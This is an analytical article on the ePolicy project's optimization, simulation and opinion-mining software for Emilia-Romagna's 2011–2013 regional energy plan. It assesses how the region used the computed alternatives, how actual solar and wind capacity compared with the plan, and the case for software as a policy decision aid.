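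The theory also assumes that people are rational and self-interested, whereas the simulators let them copy their neighbors and act on incomplete knowledge. An auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy may not work as intended if applicants don't understand why it is the best strategy.

In the program that Kotthoff and colleagues demonstrated in 2014, households submit bids each simulated year, stating the grant they want and the capacity they offer. The program picks the set of bids that provides the most capacity within the budget, and the region pays each winner the amount requested. This makes the best use of the submitted bids, but the payment rule is not truthful and gives households no reason to ask for less.

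The team also tried holding money back for better bids in later years. If $R$ is the remaining budget and $V(R)$ is the capacity that the region expects to get for it in future, the program accepts a bid that offers capacity $v$ for a grant $w$ only if

$$v > V(R) - V(R - w)$$

The bid must add more capacity than the region expects to lose later by spending the money now. The program estimates $V$ from the bids it has already seen. In preliminary runs, this method usually produced slightly more capacity than choosing the best bids one year at a time, but sometimes it produced less.

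People like Anna may also explain an odd result in the simulations: total capacity fell when the regional budget reached €1 billion. Kotthoff and colleagues suggest that a region with less money turns away some households that then install with national support alone, which leaves regional money for later applicants who need it. A region with a huge budget funds almost everyone at once. The researchers could not confirm this because the simulation has too many agents to follow individually, and they sensibly spent little more time on it, since no region has such a budget. But the same difficulty would also make it hard to find an error that produced a plausible result at €10 million.

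### Joining the simulator to the optimizer

A simulator can test a subsidy only after someone proposes it. In *What-if analysis through simulation-optimization hybrids*, Gavanelli, Milano and colleagues (2012) point out that the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of choices, so a policymaker who tries them one by one may never reach the good ones. They wanted the optimizer to search for plans that people would carry out.

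The method they tested was to learn a relation from the simulator and give it to the optimizer. Gavanelli, Riguzzi and colleagues, in *What-If Analysis through Simulation-Optimization Hybrids*, a short version of the work, describe 1,500 runs with 1,000 agents for each incentive level from 1% to 30%. A straight line fitted the results best:

$$a_{\text{solar}} = \alpha + \beta s$$

Here $s$ is the incentive level, $a_{\text{solar}}$ is the number of megawatts that people install, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the simulations. The team added this line to the optimizer's constraints, so a plan with more solar power also had to include the incentive needed to get it.

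A straight line suits a linear optimizer, but the 2013 study of regional aid produced curves. For the interest fund, Borghesi and colleagues found that a tenth-degree polynomial, which can bend up to nine times, fitted best. The simulated relation rises quickly and then levels off, so bends along the plateau are probably noise. An optimizer that maximizes this curve could settle on the top of one of these bends. Any learned relation also holds only for the prices and national subsidies in the simulation, and the Italian government changed its solar incentives considerably in 2012.

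The alternative, which was only a proposal in 2012, was to run the two programs in turn. The optimizer might produce a plan for 600 megawatts of solar power with a certain subsidy, and the simulator might show that people would install only 450. The optimizer would then produce a new plan with that limit, and the process would repeat until the simulated households installed as much as the plan assumed. This would concentrate the simulations on plans under serious consideration, although nothing guarantees that the results would ever match. The 2014 system was simpler. The simulator and the bid-selection program ran first, calculated the most solar energy that a given budget could produce, and passed this figure to the rest of the system.

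None of this work covered wind, so it could not show whether people would accept the doubling of wind power that produced most of the computed plan's saving.

### Opinion mining and social impacts

The opinion-mining component was meant to detect public opposition. According to the project summary, *ePolicy*, information about a policy's social impacts would come from online consultations and "Web 2.0" sites, where users write the content. Milano valued blogs, forums and the press because they would let policymakers learn what citizens think without asking them. She also hoped social networks would reveal people's arguments as well as their opinions.

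INESC Porto, the Portuguese partner, delivered the final software in March 2014. The ePolicy Consortium's *Prototype of the Opinion Mining System version 2* (2014) describes the software, and the consortium's *Opinion Mining Prototype Evaluation, version 2* (2014), which followed in June, evaluates it. The Porto group's two research papers on the project's publication list address a different problem, predicting which news stories will become important.

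Even software that reads every text correctly would measure only the views of people who write online. It would miss many older people, people without internet access and people who have no strong feelings about energy. Someone who posts every day counts many times over. Newspapers reflect what editors consider newsworthy. People near a proposed biomass plant have the most at stake but may write only a tiny share of the region's posts about biomass.

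The region's own online consultations were also small. A forum on green economy and energy policy, opened in September 2013, had attracted more than 350 participants by the time of the consortium's report, about one for every 13,000 residents. But participants in a consultation at least know they are addressing the government, and officials can ask them where they live.

Opinions also differ from social impacts. A plan can raise electricity bills or create jobs without anyone writing about it, and people can object loudly to a plant that does them little harm. A government can use opinion mining to anticipate resistance to a plan, but it needs data on incomes, jobs and health to find out how the plan affects people's lives.

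## Use by governments and the case for AI as a decision aid

In 2011, Emilia-Romagna used Milano's software to generate alternatives to a plan its technicians had already drafted. The region then approved the technicians' figures. Some accounts of the project give the software a larger role. Little evidence supports the claim that other governments adopted it.

### What the region did with the software

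Gavanelli and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2014 paper that the program was "used during the definition" of the 2011–2013 plan, but in the conclusion they write that it was "practically used to produce" the plan. The official documents support only the first description.

The environmental report that Regione Emilia-Romagna completed in April 2011 has a section on alternatives, with the same figures as the team's 2013 book chapter. The program took the technicians' energy total for 2013 and searched for other ways to supply it. It returned five plans for electricity and four for heating, all on the Pareto frontier for cost and air quality. One heating plan matched the technicians' air-quality score for €698 million instead of €728 million, a saving of about 4%, in addition to the €191 million saved on electricity.

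According to the report, the upper limit for each source is what the region could potentially produce. But the limits for shallow geothermal and solar heating, like the one for wind, are exactly twice the increase the technicians had planned, so the team probably doubled the technicians' figures instead of estimating each source's potential separately. The saving on heating also depended on one of these limits, because the cheaper plan used all the geothermal energy allowed.

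The report also compares the plans' effects on the other receptors. Plans with better air quality tended to improve ten of them, including climate, human health and groundwater, but to harm eleven, including sensitive landscapes, land animals and fertile soil. The report therefore advises against the extremes of the frontier and recommends considering two plans from the middle, one with the same cost as the technicians' plan and one with the same air quality. This is much more useful than the usual comparison with having no plan, though the report calls the exercise preliminary and qualitative.

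In July, the Legislative Assembly approved a range for most energy sources. The upper ends in the plan published by Regione Emilia-Romagna match the technicians' draft to the megawatt, with 850 megawatts of solar panels and 80 megawatts of wind power by 2013. Both recommended alternatives had 140 megawatts of wind power.

After a government adopts a plan, EU law requires it to explain why it chose that plan over the reasonable alternatives. Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Dichiarazione di sintesi*, the closing statement on the assessment, does not mention the software or explain why the region passed over two plans that scored better on cost and air quality. The region may have had good reasons, especially doubts about wind.

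The statement does show what concerned the plan's reviewers. The environmental authority wanted the region to allow new biomass plants in areas with poor air quality only if other sources there cut their emissions. It also wanted solar panels kept off sensitive land and enough water left in rivers with hydroelectric plants. A citizens' committee asked for stricter rules on where biomass plants could go. These requests were mostly about location, which the program's regional totals don't include.

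### What investors built by 2013

The official capacity figures for 2013 appear in Regione Valle d'Aosta's *Potenza efficiente degli impianti generatori di energia elettrica*, a table covering the Italian regions. The computed plan below is the one with the same air-quality score as the technicians' plan. All figures are in total megawatts.

| Source | Estimate for 2010 | Approved target for 2013 | Computed plan for 2013 | Actual capacity in 2013 |
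|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 300 | 306–310 | 303 | 321 |
| Photovoltaic | 230 | 600–850 | 782 | 1,814 |
| Wind | 20 | 60–80 | 140 | 19 |
| Biomass and other bioenergy | 430 | 600 | 602 | 608 |

Solar capacity was more than twice the upper target. At the yields assumed in the plan, the added panels would produce about 163 kTOE a year, almost as much as the 177 kTOE the technicians had expected from all new renewable electricity. At the plan's prices, the panels would have cost about €5.5 billion, compared with €3 billion for the entire electricity plan, but falling panel prices made the actual cost lower.

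Much of this growth came before the vote. Blitz Quotidiano (2011), citing data from GSE, the state company that manages Italy's renewable energy incentives, reported 223 megawatts of solar power in the region at the end of 2010 and 738 on 30 June 2011. When the Assembly approved a target of 600 to 850 megawatts on 26 July, the region had already passed the lower figure and had 94% of the solar power in the computed plan. The program had saved money by replacing some solar power with wind, but investors had already paid for most of the panels by the time of the vote.

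The program treated the amount of solar power as something the region could choose, but it depended largely on national incentives and the price of panels. The region added more than 500 megawatts in the first half of 2011. Growth slowed sharply after the national feed-in tariff closed to new installations in 2013. Capacity rose from 1,859 megawatts in 2014 to 1,936 in 2016, according to *Il Piano Energetico Regionale 2030* (Scapinelli, 2018), a monitoring report on the region's next energy plan.

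An optimizer can still help a regional government in this position, but it should treat solar power as uncertain. For example, planners could run the model with 600, 1,200 and 1,800 megawatts of solar capacity and look for decisions on biomass licenses and power lines that work reasonably well in all three cases. The ePolicy simulators covered households, so they could have supplied only part of the forecast. The region's 21,530 solar installations in June 2011 averaged 34 kilowatts, several times the size of a typical home system, so businesses, farms and other large investors must have accounted for most of the capacity.

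Wind power did not grow, so the region could not have achieved the saving that depended on it. Scapinelli attributes wind power's slow growth to the region's physical and environmental limits, and adds that the region's own siting rules discourage new turbines by requiring a high minimum output. Even in the next plan's more ambitious scenario, wind power reaches only 77 megawatts by 2030, about half of what the program had proposed for 2013. A limit based on wind measurements and likely siting rules would have produced a smaller saving but a more realistic plan.

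Bioenergy came within 8 megawatts of its target, although a single close result could be luck.

### Piedmont, Scotland and later use

In 2014, the University of Bologna announced that the governments of Emilia-Romagna and Piedmont had already adopted the model "with success", and that it was finalizing a partnership with the Scottish Government. It also said ARPA had used the system to evaluate the 2011–2013 plan, which is accurate if "the system" includes the prototype that came before ePolicy.

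The project's own records do not support the claim about Piedmont. The ePolicy Consortium's final list of activities, dated 31 December 2014, includes a June meeting with the region about using the results. Such a meeting might lead to adoption but is not evidence of it. The consortium's table of public bodies involved in the project lists ARPA, Italy's Ministry of Economic Development and the UK's environment department, but not Piedmont or the Scottish Government.

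The other contacts were also at an early stage. In October 2013 Milano presented ePolicy to the Italian ministry, which was interested in assessing the environmental effects of programs that distribute EU funds to the regions. In June 2014 the British partners approached the UK's energy and environment departments and its energy regulator about simulating British policies.

The project was still looking for users when it held its final conference in Bologna on 13 October 2014. In the conference program, Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Un supporto a decisioni politiche trasparenti e partecipate*, Tony Woods of the consultancy PPA Energy stresses the need to learn from potential users how the results could help them. The European Commission's *ePolicy launches platform designed to support policy-makers in their decision making processes* (2015) announces the finished platform but names no government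 that uses it. It refers to a storyboard of one way policymakers could use the tools.

Gavanelli and colleagues had expected Emilia-Romagna to use the software for its next plans. The Assembly approved a new energy plan on 1 March 2017. Scapinelli describes two scenarios in the plan, one that continues existing policies and one that aims for the EU's 2030 climate and energy targets. Officials could have used the optimizer to prepare them, but his summary doesn't mention it, and the two scenarios are very different from a set of plans along a Pareto frontier.

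The region did use another product of ePolicy, a website for public participation. It launched the site in summer 2013 and used it to consult people on how to spend EU funds in 2014–2020, while that decision was still open. The site collected comments and survey answers but did not compute policies.

### Milano's argument for software support

Milano presented her case to constraint programming researchers in Uppsala in September 2013. *Sustainable Policy Making* (Milano, O'Sullivan and Gavanelli, 2014) then set it out for a wider AI audience, and she presented it to Italian AI researchers in Pisa in December 2014. The argument begins with the complexity of policy. Every political decision affects the economy and the environment and provokes some reaction from society. Gavanelli and colleagues add that no single person can consider all these effects "without introducing vast approximations".

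Government plans are not the work of a single person. Five of the region's directorates contributed to the 2011–2013 plan, along with ARPA and other bodies, and the region held 22 public meetings that drew more than 2,000 attendances. Such a process lacks a consistent way to combine the contributions. An agriculture official may know about biomass and a health official about air pollution, but neither can work out by hand how a change in one energy source affects 23 receptors. Software does this well, but it also relies on large approximations, such as assuming that all effects grow in proportion to the amount built.

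The case for AI as a decision aid also depends on software being able to compare alternatives before the government decides. The 2011 exercise did this, with the comparison ready more than three months before the vote. But the program could compare only the options its designers had included, and all its plans supplied the same amount of renewable energy. None replaced a power plant with better insulation. Yet in his preface to the Regione Emilia-Romagna plan, Gian Carlo Muzzarelli, the regional minister responsible for energy, called efficiency and energy saving the region's first choice. The plan aimed to save 471 kTOE a year by 2013, more than twice the new renewable electricity that the program was rearranging. The model may therefore have left out the most important alternatives.

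Milano leaves the decision to people, who set the objectives and choose among the computed plans. In her summary for the 2014 conference, she described the tool as a guide for planners to a plan's environmental effects, public and private costs, and social acceptability. This division makes sense because the region's politicians had information that the model lacked, including how people in the hills felt about turbines. The politicians kept the technicians' wind target and so avoided a plan that would have missed its own target by even more.

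Milano herself warns that policymakers distrust tools built by outsiders, and she recommends designing and validating the tools with the people who will use them. Her team largely did so, and its cooperation with ARPA and the region's technicians probably helped get the program's results into an official report. But validation by users mainly shows whether the results look credible to them. The wind limit, for example, was far too high even though it appeared in a report written by ARPA and the region's energy office.

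### Judgment inside the model

In a 2023 letter in *Nature*, Canali and Barone-Adesi argued that AI cannot give policy advice free of judgment. Milano's system partly addresses this objection because users state their objectives openly. It also produces a set of plans, so users don't have to decide in advance how much clean air is worth. In 2011 they could see that matching the air quality of the technicians' plan would cost €2,823 million and that the best air quality available would cost €4,045 million, though whether the improvement was worth the extra money remained a political question.

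Other judgments are made earlier, when the objectives are chosen, and are harder to see. The environmental report treats air quality as the most important receptor and uses it as the only environmental objective. Because eleven receptors tend to get worse as air quality improves, a program designed to protect landscapes or farmland would have favored different plans. If landscape had been a third objective, the computed plan might not have dominated the technicians' plan, because it had more wind turbines.

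Experts also used judgment when they graded the links in the coaxial matrices, as did the researchers when they turned the grades into numbers and set the limits. The region published the matrices in its environmental report, so outsiders could at least question individual grades. To judge the computed plans properly, they would also need to know where each limit came from and how changing it would affect the plans.

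Whoever selects the alternatives can influence the decision. At the 2014 conference, Marijn Janssen of Delft University of Technology pointed out that online simulations let the public explore policies but can also push people in a particular direction. Politicians who see five plans from a frontier of infinitely many can be steered in the same way. They can protect themselves by asking for new runs with different objectives and limits, which is much easier with the 2014 web application than with the prototype.

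Making objectives explicit does not show that the software leads to better decisions. Milano and colleagues wrote that improving policy decisions could have a "huge beneficial impact", but the 2011 exercise did not measure any such benefit. A modest test would be to record which plan officials prefer before and after they see the alternatives, and why. In 2011, the upper targets for renewable electricity and heating were the same before and after the comparison.
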